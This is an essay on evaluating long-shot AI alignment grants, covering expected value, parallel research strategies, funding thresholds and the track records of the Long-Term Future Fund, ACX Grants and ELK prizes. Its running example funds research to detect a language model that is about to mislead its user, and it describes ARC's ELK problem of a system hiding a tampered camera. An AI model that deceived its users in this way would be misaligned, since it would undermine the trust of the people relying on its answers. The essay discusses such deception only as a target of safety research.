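Few of the odds in an alignment grant are this small. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, made a similar point in 2013, complaining that people often treat a modest chance as if it were a tiny one. The $60,000 project has only a 0.3% chance of changing how anyone builds AI, but people act on odds like that all the time. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who note that driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, yet nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a seatbelt. Even the project's 0.01% chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe is 100 times the risk of dying on that drive.

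Even in the 0.01% case, the project would only lower the risk of a catastrophe. If it lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points, the grant has a one in a billion chance of preventing a catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill's figures lead to a similar result. They say that, by conservative estimates, spending $1 billion on AI safety reduces the risk by about 1 in 100,000. If the benefit is proportional to the spending, $60,000 reduces it by about 1 in 1.7 billion.

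A funder who ignores chances below one in a million would drop the last row of its expected-value sum. That alone would reduce the project's value from $1.40 to $1.23 per dollar, still above the bar of $1.20. But if the funder values useful research only because it might eventually help avert a catastrophe, the other rows depend on the same tiny chance, so the funder would have to drop them too.

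*Some thoughts on fanaticism* defends ignoring tiny probabilities but argues that people should combine related decisions before judging whether a probability is small enough to ignore. A seatbelt makes almost no difference on a one-mile trip, but the lifetime risk of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100. On this view, a small donation to safety research is part of a much larger effort whose chance of success is not negligible. A reader replied that drivers can influence their own future decisions about seatbelts, whereas one donor has little influence over how humanity handles catastrophic risks. Large funders can therefore use the argument more easily than small ones. Coefficient Giving, which is on track to spend over $1 billion in 2026, can treat a $60,000 grant as part of its own programme with a 1-in-100,000 effect, while an individual donor would have to count other people's donations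 to do the same.

Combining decisions doesn't justify funding every project. The essay imagines an independent alignment researcher whose work reduces the risk by one part in a hundred billion billion. In that case, it favors giving the money to a charity that helps people now.

Some of the resistance to long shots may come from wanting to make a difference oneself, which Greaves and several co-authors distinguish from wanting the world to go well. Safety research makes one of the worst outcomes slightly less likely, so a donor who is cautious about how the world turns out has a reason to fund it. But the grant will almost certainly change nothing, which gives a donor who is cautious about their own impact a reason to avoid it.

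Greaves and her co-authors argue that this second kind of caution can lead to a worse result for everyone. Suppose 1,000 donors each choose between helping one person for certain and taking a 10% chance of helping 20. If they all choose certainty, they help 1,000 people. If they all take the chance and their results are independent, they help about 2,000, with less than a one-in-a-million chance of helping fewer than 1,000. About nine tenths of the donors will have helped no one, but that matters only if their aim was personal impact. The example fits alignment projects less well, because their results aren't independent. If a line of research rests on a mistake, all the projects in it can fail together.

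### When failure costs more than the grant

A failed project can do harm beyond the loss of its budget. The $60,000 project has $87,000 of expected benefits and $3,000 of expected harm. To clear a bar of $1.20 per dollar, it needs a net value of $72,000, so it can tolerate up to $15,000 of expected harm. If speeding up the development of more capable AI would do $1 million of damage, a 1.5% chance that the project does this would use up that entire allowance. A failed alignment project can have this effect if, for example, its method for reading a model's internal activity is useless for detecting deception but helps engineers train better models. A successful project can have the same effect, so choosing projects with better odds wouldn't remove the risk.

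Projects also use the time of experienced researchers. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, once thought the Long-Term Future Fund should support most people who could get into a machine-learning PhD programme at any university, and about as many others, such as strong programmers, if they were motivated, worked full-time and had good mentors. He thought this because mentors had useful ideas that ordinary, competent research could develop. But there weren't enough mentors, and they would spend their time with the strongest applicants. Shah thought the weakest applicants, who would have no mentor, weren't worth funding at the time.

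Under his argument, a funder can reject an applicant without thinking they lack ability. It also means that a grant can displace other work. Suppose a mentor spends two hours a week on the $60,000 project for 26 weeks, and would otherwise use the time for research worth $300 an hour. That adds $15,600 to the cost and lowers the project's value from $1.40 to about $1.11 per dollar, which is below the bar. Shah hoped that written explanations would eventually let people work productively without a mentor. Where that has happened, this cost is lower, and so is the risk of funding someone who works alone.

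John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, worries that a large number of useless projects would harm the field. He compares alignment with cancer research. Cancer drugs fail in clinical trials more often than drugs for other diseases, and he finds it plausible that a 90% cut in cancer funding would mostly remove the failures and leave the benefits about the same. He then imagines governments putting $100 billion a year into alignment. People whose projects were only nominally about alignment would soon make up more than 90% of the field. They would judge one another's papers and advise on grants, using standards of success that had little to do with whether the work helped. Good researchers would struggle to find one another, and newcomers would mostly learn to do useless work.

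Cancer research can make progress despite badly directed money because clinical trials eventually show which treatments work, but alignment has no equally good test. Wentworth would prefer no funding to public funding, largely because he expects the money to speed up AI capabilities as well. Apart from that effect, he was unsure whether badly directed money would do net harm, but he was confident that it would do at most a tenth of the good its size suggested.

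Others in the same discussion were unconvinced. One pointed out that machine learning is a huge field with a lot of public money, and it still makes progress. Experiments show whether a method works, and the top conferences reject about three quarters of the papers they receive. Interpretability might benefit from similar checks. Another critic credited France's strength in mathematics to its many secure, publicly funded positions. Someone replied that other mathematicians can check a proof, while an alignment paper can contain correct mathematics that has nothing to do with real AI systems. Wentworth accepted that interpretability gets useful feedback from experiments, but worried that researchers would crowd into the questions that are easy to test and neglect the most dangerous ones.

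His warning applies less directly to small private grants. He thought that existing funders, despite their faults, understood the problem well enough to favour useful work, and one more $60,000 project can't change a field's standards. But thousands could, even though each funder can truthfully say that its own grant is too small to matter. Outsiders can at least repeat the detection project's test of whether its method beats simple alternatives. It's much harder to check whether a method that detects misleading answers from today's models would also work on a more capable system that was trying to avoid detection.

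## The view that only the comparison with other uses of the money matters

A funder who shares all these doubts still has to decide what to do with the $60,000. The money could go to another project or cause, or stay in the bank, and each option has its own odds. On the comparative view, a low chance of success is no objection to a grant if the money can't buy anything better. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum post *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism* asked why donors who want to be selective don't just start with the most cost-effective cause and work down the list until their money runs out.

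A funder can use a ranking of proposals to decide which to fund first, but one who is free to keep the money also needs some other way to decide where on the list to stop.

### What equal odds leave to compare

Suppose projects A and B have the same probability of success, p. Their successes are worth V_A and V_B, and they cost C_A and C_B. A is the better buy if

p × V_A ÷ C_A > p × V_B ÷ C_B.

When projects A and B have the same probability of success, p, it cancels out of the comparison, and A is the better use of money if V_A ÷ C_A is larger than V_B ÷ C_B, where V is the value of success and C is the project's cost. The choice also depends on counterfactual impact, which the charity Founders Pledge lists first among the factors it considers in a grant.

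If a project has an even chance of finding another funder, a grant to it gets credit for only half of the expected benefit.

| Project | Cost | Value of success | Chance it happens anyway | Value per dollar at 3% odds | At 1.5% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60,000 | $5 million | 50% | $1.25 | $0.63 | $0.42 |
| B | $60,000 | $4 million | 0% | $2.00 | $1.00 | $0.67 |
| C | $30,000 | $3 million | 0% | $3.00 | $1.50 | $1.00 |

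Project C ranks first whatever the odds of success. But with a funding bar of $1.20 per dollar, the funder should support all three projects at 3% odds, only C at 1.5%, and none at 1%.

The odds don't cancel if a project can do harm whether or not it succeeds. Suppose C has an expected harm of $21,000. At 3% odds, C still returns more per dollar than B, $2.30 against $2.00. At 1%, C returns only $0.30 and falls behind B, because the expected benefit shrinks while the harm stays the same. For the odds to cancel, they also have to be equal at every level of success, not only the lower ones.

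### Ten projects with the same odds

In a simplified example, ten researchers each ask for $60,000, and each project is worth $5 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If each has a 3% chance of success, its expected value is $150,000, or $2.50 per dollar, and all ten clear the bar of $1.20 per dollar. If each has a 1% chance, its expected value is $50,000, or $0.83 per dollar, and none does. A project needs a 1.44% chance of success to meet the bar.

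In both cases, every applicant can truthfully tell the funder that the other nine are no better. That justifies a grant only if the money must go to one of the ten, perhaps because a donor gave it on that condition. The funder should then pick from the ten even if each has only a 1% chance of success. If it can afford only three, it can choose any three, even by lot.

A funder with more freedom should compare the ten projects with other uses of its money. If each project has a 1% chance of success, spending $600,000 on all ten yields an expected value of $500,000, compared with $720,000 elsewhere. At 3%, a funder who refuses them because nearly all will fail gives up an expected $1.5 million for $720,000.

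### What else the money could buy

Other uses of the money are often harder to value than the projects. Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, described how Open Philanthropy approached this problem when recommending grants to the foundation Good Ventures. He compared grants with the "last dollar", meaning the money the foundation would otherwise save and spend much later, as it used up its capital.

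In 2015 his team had set a minimum for the value of that dollar. The foundation could always give cash to extremely poor people on a very large scale, so a grant had to look better than cash. GiveWell estimated that its other top charities were three to seven times as cost-effective as cash transfers.

By the end of 2016, Karnofsky tentatively guessed that the last dollar would do more good than a dollar given to those charities, though the charities had not become any worse. He imagined four ways in which the foundation might later find billions of dollars' worth of better opportunities. For example, an outstanding cause, such as reducing the risks of advanced AI, might be able to use far more money. If each of the four had an independent 10% chance of making the last dollar five times as good as one given to the top charities, there was a 34% chance that at least one would. On average,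 the last dollar would therefore do about 1.7 times as much good as a dollar given to the charities, even if it did no good when none of the four happened.

Karnofsky had very little confidence in this estimate and found it of little use for judging particular grants. He also thought the foundation shouldn't change its giving every time he changed his mind, because then grantees and other donors couldn't plan. So Open Philanthropy kept a second limit, a budget of 5% of the available capital each year, and reduced spending on any cause slowly.

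Saving is an option for a small funder too. If it invests the $60,000 at 5% and next year's best project returns $1.20 per dollar, waiting is worth $1.26 for each dollar it has today. If a year's delay makes the research 10% less useful, that falls to about $1.13. EA Funds argues for giving early because organisations take time to build, and it expects much larger donations to arrive soon.

NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, points out a different mistake, treating what something is worth as the price to pay for it. He estimated that good headphones were worth at least $6,000 to him, but excellent ones cost less than $500, so he had no reason to pay $6,000. Similarly, human survival may be worth trillions of dollars, but a funder should still look for the cheapest way to make it more likely.

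This distinction makes a large difference to his figures. He cites an Open Philanthropy estimate of $20 billion for each basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) of risk removed, which seems meant for deciding whether reducing the risk beats giving to global development. He suggests about $5.4 million per basis point for choosing among projects that reduce the risk. That is what the field could afford if its entire funds had to eliminate the whole risk. He thinks funders should be eager to fund projects at that price.

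Greaves and MacAskill conservatively estimate that $1 billion would reduce existential risk by 1 in 100,000, or $10 billion per basis point. A $60,000 grant at that rate is cheap by the standard of $20 billion per basis point, but about 1,900 times too expensive by the standard of $5.4 million.

NunoSempere also tried to estimate the cost-effectiveness of ordinary technical AI safety research, as a benchmark for other projects to beat. His estimate ranged from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, and SoGive, which commissioned the work, questioned several of his inputs. That nearly 700-fold range is too wide to help decide whether to fund a project with a 3% chance of success but not one with a 1% chance.

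Comparing similar projects is easier. If ten researchers are all trying to build a detector of misleading answers, the funder can rank them without knowing what a working detector is worth, because that value also cancels out. But the funder needs to know it to compare the detector with malaria nets or with saving the money.

### Ten separate chances or one shared one

One set of ten projects can be better than another even if every project has the same odds of success. If each has a 3% chance and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%.

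Now suppose all ten rest on one assumption, for instance that when a model is about to mislead its user, its internal activity contains signs of this that people can read. The assumption has a 30% chance of being true. If it is true, each project has an independent 10% chance of success, and if it is false, all ten fail. Each project still has a 3% chance overall, and the expected number of successes is still 0.3. But the chance of at least one success falls to 0.3 × (1 − 0.9^10), or about 19.5%. When there are any successes, there are 1.5 on average instead of 1.1.

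If every success adds another $5 million, a risk-neutral funder has no reason to prefer ten independent projects to ten that share an assumption. The choice matters if all ten are trying to build the same detector and a second working one adds nothing. The tenth independent project then raises the chance of having a detector by 2.3 percentage points, worth $1.90 per dollar spent, while the tenth project that shares the assumption raises it by only 1.2 points, worth $0.97. A funder that requires at least $1.20 per dollar should support all ten independent projects but only seven of those that share the assumption, even though every project has the same 3% chance of success.

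### Trying several approaches at once

Economists at the RAND Corporation, which advised the US military, studied this kind of choice in weapons development. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) thought the case for the Air Force backing several designs at once was clearest when it wanted a large technical advance, was very unsure which design was best, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system.

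Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, goes through an example that Nelson published in 1961. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. Building and testing a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Each prototype has a 40% chance of being good, in which case it needs another $50 million and 20 months of development. Otherwise it needs another $100 million and 50 months. If the Air Force tests several prototypes and any of them is good, it develops a good one.

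The table compares building prototypes at the same time with building up to three one after another, stopping at the first good one. The last column adds $1 million for each month until the aircraft is ready.

| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
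| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Up to three in turn | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

Two prototypes are cheaper and faster than one, because the extra $10 million makes an expensive development less likely. Nelson concluded that building three at once was best if delay cost $1 million a month. Scherer objected that Nelson had left out building prototypes one after another, which is slower but costs the least. Research that can wait should therefore be done in sequence more often than research with a deadline.

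The American atomic bomb programme is an extreme case of parallel research. Officials began with five methods of producing the material for a bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four into production. Scherer notes that officials' ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were among the favourites in December 1941, but officials cancelled the centrifuge plant less than a year later. A funder that backed only the favourite could easily have chosen a method that failed.

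Scherer also found that the best number of parallel attempts rises as each one's chance of success falls. This holds only when a single attempt is worth its cost, so poor odds alone are not a reason to fund more projects. In Scherer's calculations, an attempt costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of producing benefits that last until year 25. If the benefits are worth $25,000 a year, the best plan confined to one year is to make 108 attempts. If they are worth $7,500 a year, no plan makes a profit, however many attempts it includes, because the benefits total less than $100,000 after discounting and a 1% chance of them is worth less than $1,000.

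### Paying for a cheap first stage

According to the summary of *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, parallel work is especially attractive if its early stages can remove much of the uncertainty. A cheap early test can even make a project worth funding when it otherwise wouldn't be.

The ten projects with a 1% chance of success return $0.83 per dollar if each researcher gets $60,000 upfront. The funder could instead start by giving each researcher $10,000 for a month to try the detection method on one small model and compare it with a trivial baseline. If two in ten methods pass this test, and every project that would eventually have succeeded is among them, then each project that passes has a 5% chance of success, and the remaining $50,000 buys $250,000 of expected value. The funder spends an average of $20,000 per applicant and still gets the original $50,000 of expected value,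 or $2.50 per dollar.

The result depends on the quality of the test. If it rejects half of the projects that would have succeeded, the return falls to $1.25, barely above the bar. If passing is unrelated to eventual success, the return is $0.50, worse than funding the projects outright. Staging also requires someone to read the results, and a researcher may not leave a job for one month's pay.

When projects share an assumption, a funder can also learn about the others from one result. In the earlier example, a single success would raise the odds of the other nine from 3% to 10%, because it would show that the assumption was true. One failure would lower them only to about 2.8%. A funder paying for all its projects at once should therefore spread its money across different assumptions. One that can wait for results may learn more by starting with a project whose result would change the odds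 of many others.

### Which long shot to try first

The spread of possible outcomes can also decide between options that otherwise look equal. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) imagines a woman called Pandora facing several closed boxes. Each contains an unknown prize and costs a known amount to open. She can open them in any order and stop whenever she likes, but she keeps only the best prize she has found.

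Weitzman proved that she should give each box a reservation value. This is the prize that, if she already had it, would leave her indifferent between stopping and paying to open the box. She opens the box with the highest reservation value first and works down, stopping once her best prize exceeds the reservation value of every box still closed. For a box that costs c and holds either a prize R, with probability p, or nothing, the reservation value is

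z = R − c ÷ p.

Suppose two $60,000 projects both have an expected value of $150,000. One has a 3% chance of producing $5 million, and the other a 30% chance of producing $500,000.

- Long shot: z = $5,000,000 − $60,000 ÷ 0.03 = $3,000,000
- Safer project: z = $500,000 − $60,000 ÷ 0.3 = $300,000

The funder should try the long shot first, because if it succeeds, the safer project couldn't improve on it and the funder can stop. A funder that starts with the safer project will want to try the long shot whatever happens. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of later work, explains a similar example by saying that opening the riskier box first tells the searcher more about what to do next.

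The advantage is small, though. Starting with the long shot gives an expected net gain of $177,300, compared with $175,500 for starting with the safer project. The $1,800 difference comes from the 3% chance of saving the second $60,000.

Weitzman's example shows that the project to try first needn't be the one worth more on its own. A company is considering two technologies, alpha and omega. Alpha is cheaper and quicker to develop, less variable, and much better on average. If the company can develop only one, alpha is worth 55.5 and omega 19.7. If it can develop one and then decide whether to develop the other, it should start with omega, which has a small chance of a very large saving. The advantage is slight, since starting with omega is worth 56.3 and starting with alpha is worth 55.9.

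The rule gives no reason to prefer any one of ten identical projects. If their prizes are the same but their odds or costs differ, the funder should start with the highest chance of success per dollar. Olszewski and Weber note in *A More General Pandora Rule?* that Weitzman's solution doesn't cover cases where the payoff depends on every prize found. Such cases are common in alignment research. For example, a software library can still be useful after someone else builds a better detector.

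Weitzman also expected a deadline to favour less risky options. Unlike Pandora, who sees each prize before she decides whether to open another box, a funder may have to pay for the second project before it knows how the first turned out.

### When the whole situation looks hopeless

Some people think every alignment project has poor odds because humanity is unlikely to survive. Eliezer Yudkowsky took this position in a post announcing a "Death with Dignity" strategy for his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He thought people would struggle to stay motivated by such a small chance of survival, and proposed judging their work by how much it raises the log odds of survival.

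The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. The gain from a project, measured in bits, is

log₂(odds after the project ÷ odds before it),

so each doubling of the odds counts as one bit. *MIRI's death with dignity but in 80 seconds* describes this as a change of goal. Someone who no longer expects humanity to survive can still succeed at making survival more likely. A reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepts that goal for the sake of argument but finds the talk of dignity demotivating.

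Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disagreed with most of Yudkowsky's empirical claims but liked the measure, because people with very different levels of pessimism could use it to agree on how much a project helps. He gave the example of a major theoretical breakthrough that might lower his own estimate of the risk from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. Christiano's estimate would fall by ten times as many percentage points, but the two improvements would be nearly equal in bits, at about 1.2 for Christiano and 1.0 for Yudkowsky.

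Log odds can help two funders rank alignment projects together even if they disagree about the overall danger, but log odds don't determine whether either funder should pay for any of the projects. A gain of one bit raises a survival estimate of 50% by about 17 percentage points, an estimate of 1% by about one point, and an estimate of 0.1% by about a tenth of a point. If the alternative is a charity that saves lives now, the more pessimistic funder has less reason than the other to fund the same project.

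A funder can also go wrong by applying the measure to each outcome separately. Suppose the chance of survival is 1%. One project will certainly raise it to 2%, and another has a 1% chance of raising it to 99%. Both raise the overall chance to about 2%, a gain of about one bit. But averaging the bits over the second project's two outcomes gives only 0.13, which makes that project look nearly eight times worse than it is.

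Yudkowsky rejected one argument that applicants might draw from his pessimism, which is that everyone should act as if an unlikely plan will work because otherwise all is lost anyway. He replied that people who reason like this rarely stop at one convenient assumption. After two independent assumptions that are each 10% likely, they are planning for a situation with a 1% chance of being real. He also thought such plans usually did harm and took resources from people preparing for the situation they actually expected.

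### How the bar moved at one fund

Funders can't calculate an exact return per dollar, but they still have to set a cutoff for which grants to fund. In August 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* showed donors what their next dollar would buy. A marginal grant is one a funder would add if it had slightly more money, or drop if it had slightly less.

The fund's managers scored applications from −5 to +5 and approved those whose average score exceeded a threshold. The threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5 until July 2023, and 2.9 by August. To illustrate these thresholds, the managers ranked six months of real applications by score and wrote fictional versions of projects that would qualify at different levels of funding.

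| Money raised over six months | A project that would newly qualify |
|---|---|
| $1 million | A year for a researcher with a machine-learning PhD to develop a new approach to interpretability ($120,000) |
| $5 million | Nine months for a recent master's graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher ($75,000) |
| $7.5 million | A year in a new research area for a PhD graduate whose previous grant had produced no substantial results ($85,000) |
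| $10 million | Six months for a junior software engineer to continue alignment research at a notable institution ($40,000) |

Another $2.5 million from donors would let the fund go further down its list before the money runs out, but it wouldn't change the junior engineer's chances of success.

Linchuan Zhang, one of the managers, also described a type of applicant similar to the one in the $60,000 example. A fairly prominent researcher's mentee asks for six to twelve months' pay to explore a project that the mentor is excited about but the fund's managers are not. Zhang thought the typical application of this kind would score slightly below the 2.5 threshold and just above the old threshold of 2.0. The fund would probably have approved it in October 2022 and rejected it that December.

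These scores are rough. The managers wanted to know whether an application would reach the threshold, so they scored it less carefully if it was clearly above or below. NunoSempere, who thought the fund spent only about an hour on each grant, decided against using the fund as a benchmark, partly because its returns diminished quickly as it gave away more.

In November 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund published another set of fictionalised cases, all at or just below its bar. One was a $60,000 grant for six months of independent research on how language models understand time and how to detect their deception. The applicant had already published at major machine-learning venues, unlike the researcher in the running example. Others were $105,000 for work on safety standards for DNA synthesis and $25,000 to help a lawyer finish a book. The managers judged them all about equally cost-effective,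 although their costs and chances of success must have differed widely.

One reader asked whether applicants near the funding bar would pass if they asked for 10% to 25% less. They can, if the cut doesn't damage the work. For example, a project with an expected value of $66,000 returns $1.10 per dollar if it costs $60,000, and $1.22 if it costs $54,000.

The fund generally didn't save money from one year to the next. If it received a windfall, it planned to look for more applications and lower its bar. Its managers thought they had no special expertise in when to spend and couldn't invest idle money well, and donors had complained about slow spending. The money mostly had to go to whoever was applying at the time, so being as good as the other applicants counted for a lot. However much money they raised, the managers refused to fund anything they expected to do net harm. They left donors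 to compare the fund with other uses of the money, and asked those who knew of a sufficiently better use to give elsewhere or save the money.

The Long-Term Future Fund had about $3.7 million left when it closed in 2026. Its managers set aside three quarters for existing applications and similar projects, and gave the rest to the fund's successor. They wrote that they liked this plan partly because they wouldn't have to lower their funding bar significantly to spend the balance.

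The closure left other donors with the same choice. Giving What We Can, a charity that advises donors, had relied on the Long-Term Future Fund and one other fund to spend the money in its Risks and Resilience Fund, and both were closing. According to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, the charity approached eight possible replacements, but only one, a fund for nuclear weapons policy, was ready for evaluation in 2026. It will therefore hold at least part of the donations it receives from October until it has evaluated more funds in early 2027.

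Those evaluations assess whether a fund is among the most cost-effective places to give in its area, and Giving What We Can warns that the "answer can be no". If it is, Giving What We Can's researchers expect to choose projects themselves, with expert advice. Donors can already give to the Transformative AI Fund through its website, though Giving What We Can doesn't yet recommend it.

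## What the record of funded projects shows

The running example gives the researcher a 70% chance of delivering the work and a 20% chance that others use it, but both figures are illustrative. To get real ones, a funder would have to check what became of earlier grants. Few people who have done this have published their findings, and those who did counted different things.

### Twenty-three grants from the Long-Term Future Fund

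The most useful count is from 2021, when Sempere looked up the results of 23 grants that the Long-Term Future Fund made in November 2018 and April 2019 (*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*). By then the grantees had been given at least two years to produce something. He searched for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum and consulted few other people, aiming to get most of the value of a full evaluation in a fraction of the time.

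| Outcome | Grants | Share of grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat expectations | 6 | 26% | $178,500 | 22% |
| Met expectations | 5 | 22% | $147,250 | 18% |
| Fell short of hopes | 3 | 13% | $80,000 | 10% |
| Failed | 3 | 13% | $110,000 | 14% |
| Too little information to judge | 6 | 26% | $287,900 | 36% |
| All grants | 23 | | $803,650 | |

Sempere summed this up as a success rate of 30 to 40%. Part of him found that disappointing, though he thought it might mean that a hits-based fund was taking about the right amount of risk. The same table gives 6 of 23 (26%) if only grants that beat expectations count as successes, 11 of 23 (48%) if grants that met expectations count too, and 11 of 17 (65%) if the six grants with very little information are also left out. Sempere doesn't explain his range, but counting only the grants that beat expectations and leaving out those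 six gives 6 of 17 (35%), which would fit.

The success rate is 48% if all six unknown grants failed and 65% if they did as well as the rest. Sempere was at first inclined to read silence as failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he found that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. The true rate is therefore probably between the two. The unknown grants were larger, averaging about $48,000 compared with $30,000 for the others, so nobody outside the fund could easily tell what more than a third of the money had achieved. Sempere left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest.

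Even if everyone agreed on what to count, 23 grants is a small sample. Six successes in 23 would be unsurprising if the true rate were anywhere from about 10% to 48%.

These figures also measure success against expectations, which can be modest. One $39,000 grant went to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. But Sempere thought its value depended on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change, and he couldn't tell whether they had. A $50,000 grant supported a community centre in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. The centre survived, according largely to its organiser, and Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected.

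Neither grant paid for alignment research, so the table doesn't give a base rate for research projects. It does suggest that a similar review of them would mostly measure delivery, not use. Suppose the researcher in the $60,000 project publishes a paper that nobody uses. Given the chances above, that is the most likely outcome, so a reviewer could fairly call the project as successful as expected. A rate of 48% or 65% is therefore some evidence about the 70% chance of delivery, but very little about the 20% chance of use.

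The fund made many more grants after April 2019, but there seems to be no comparable public table for them.

### Seventy-three grants from a blog

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, runs a grants programme and publishes what the grantees tell him. His *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* (2025) covers 73 grants, totalling about $3 million, from two rounds in late 2021 and early 2024. Most had nothing to do with AI, and their subjects ranged from deworming drugs to land taxes.

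Alexander doesn't give an overall success rate. He does list what grantees had already accomplished:

- better living or slaughter conditions for 30 million fish
- the prediction market Manifold
- thousands of jobs in Rwanda and other developing countries
- a new voting system in Seattle
- between a few dozen and a few hundred lives saved in Nigeria through better care at birth

Each item traces back to one grant, so the list covers 5 of the 73 grants, or 7%. Alexander thinks it understates the programme's success, because many projects hadn't yet produced results and others had done good that was hard to measure. But he was unsure about one of the five, the Seattle group's campaign for approval voting. The city council proposed a competing system, and voters narrowly chose the council's.

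He lists other achievements as intermediate results, such as getting the Australian government to take the risks of AI more seriously. In his view, even a law on AI safety isn't an end result unless it prevents a catastrophe. Intermediate results can also become less promising. One grantee had got a bill to reward kidney donors in front of Congress, and Alexander cited prediction markets that gave it a 45% chance of passing. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), which announced his third round, reported that the odds of its passing that year were down to 25%.

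Alexander had received no update on 17 of the 73 grants. Thirteen of these were among the 40 older grants and four among the 33 newer ones, so updates were missing most often for the projects that had had the most time to succeed. A missing update didn't always mean that a project had failed. Some requests for updates had gone to spam folders, and one organisation that sent nothing had already influenced Congress with its proposals for reforming science funding. Alexander could find no trace of two others.

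The grantees who do reply have reasons to sound positive. In 2022, Alexander asked the first group to rate their progress from 1 to 10, where 5 meant about as well as expected. Astral Codex Ten reported an average of 6.5. Of the 33 ratings published alongside individual projects, 24 were above 5 and five were below it. Alexander suggested that applicants might have underestimated their chances, might be exaggerating their progress, or might have done better than anyone expected, partly because a much richer funder had since supported several of them. Projects can also be dropped despite high early ratings. One team rated its progress 10 on software to check the design of drug trials, but later left the project for AI safety research.

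Alexander also tried to estimate the value of the whole programme. The start-ups among his grantees were worth about $50 million, and a very early investor might have owned 5% of them, worth $2.5 million. About a fifth of the grants had gone to start-ups, so if the charitable grants did equally well, they were worth another $10 million. That would make the programme worth roughly four times its cost. He treats this only as a sanity check. Three companies account for all of the $50 million, and one of them accounts for much of it. The calculation also assumes how well the charitable grants did, which is what a donor would want to know.

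None of the 73 grants paid for anything quite like six months of independent interpretability research. The closest was a grant to help Luca De Leo get started in AI safety research, and he now runs the AI safety group at the University of Buenos Aires. Another helped an anonymous graduate student travel to interviews for professorships, and that person now leads AI safety research at a university. A third paid for an AI safety workshop, which took place. Alexander was most impressed by Good Ancestors, an Australian lobbying group that gave evidence on AI safety to the country's Senate. He thinks its work goes a substantial way towards justifying the cost of the whole programme.

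The drug-trial team ended up contributing to interpretability research at Anthropic. A political candidate Alexander had supported lost the election and went to work on AI policy. Both grants failed by their original goals, but someone who wanted more people working on AI safety might count them among the best. Moving into the field isn't one of the four levels of success, though it can come before any of them.

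Sempere found that grantees with experience of the work they proposed did significantly better than those without it. Alexander was disappointed to find that people with obvious credentials usually did better than small, scrappy teams, although Manifold was an exception. The researcher in the running example has just finished a mentoring programme, so the average success rate across all grantees is probably too optimistic for this project.

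### Prizes and training programmes

Contests offer a different kind of record, with many short attempts at one problem. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) asked the public for ways of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. The goal is to train an AI system to answer straightforward questions honestly when it knows the answer, even if people can't check. In ARC's main example, a camera guards a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows one, the system should say that the diamond is gone. The $60,000 project's problem, detecting that a model is about to mislead its user, is related but easier.

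The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had a list of counterexamples, situations in which known methods would fail. In its contest rules, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC promised $5,000 for any proposal that survived the whole list, even if ARC could then break it with a new one. A proposal could win $50,000 if ARC hadn't considered it before and either found it promising enough or needed a new idea to break it.

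The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, which comes close to counting as use by other researchers. But most entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and ARC published counterexamples to the main families of proposals, including those that won prizes.

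So 16% of the proposals won a prize and, as far as ARC's results show, none solved the problem. That share mostly reflects the standard ARC set for a prize. An earlier contest, the AI Alignment Prize, drew 99 entries and made 17 awards (about 17%) over four rounds between 2017 and 2019, according to LessWrong's page on it. The similarity means little, because organisers can choose how many people to reward. A contest entry also takes much less work than a six-month project.

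Refine, an incubator run by the AI safety company Conjecture with money from the Long-Term Future Fund, is unusual because its organiser set a demanding target and reported missing it. He wanted to produce researchers with their own, radically different approaches to alignment, but reported in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* that none of the five participants in 2022 met that goal. Two were pursuing their own ideas, which weren't radically different from existing ones. One was still developing an approach, another had found an opportunity to help the field grow, and the last felt they needed more training.

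Refine did well by the easier standards of whether the work was delivered and whether the participants were satisfied. The participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. They all said they would highly recommend the programme and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. The organiser came to doubt whether the target was the right one, and decided not to run the programme again in the foreseeable future.

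Most training programmes measure whether their participants go on to work in the field. AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams with a research mentor for a few weeks. The camp commissioned an assessment from Arb Research, where Holton and Yagudin surveyed and tracked past participants and estimated that 5–10% of them plausibly become AI safety researchers. Arb's directors are alumni of the camp, and the camp's organisers commented on the report before publication, though Holton carried out the investigation independently.

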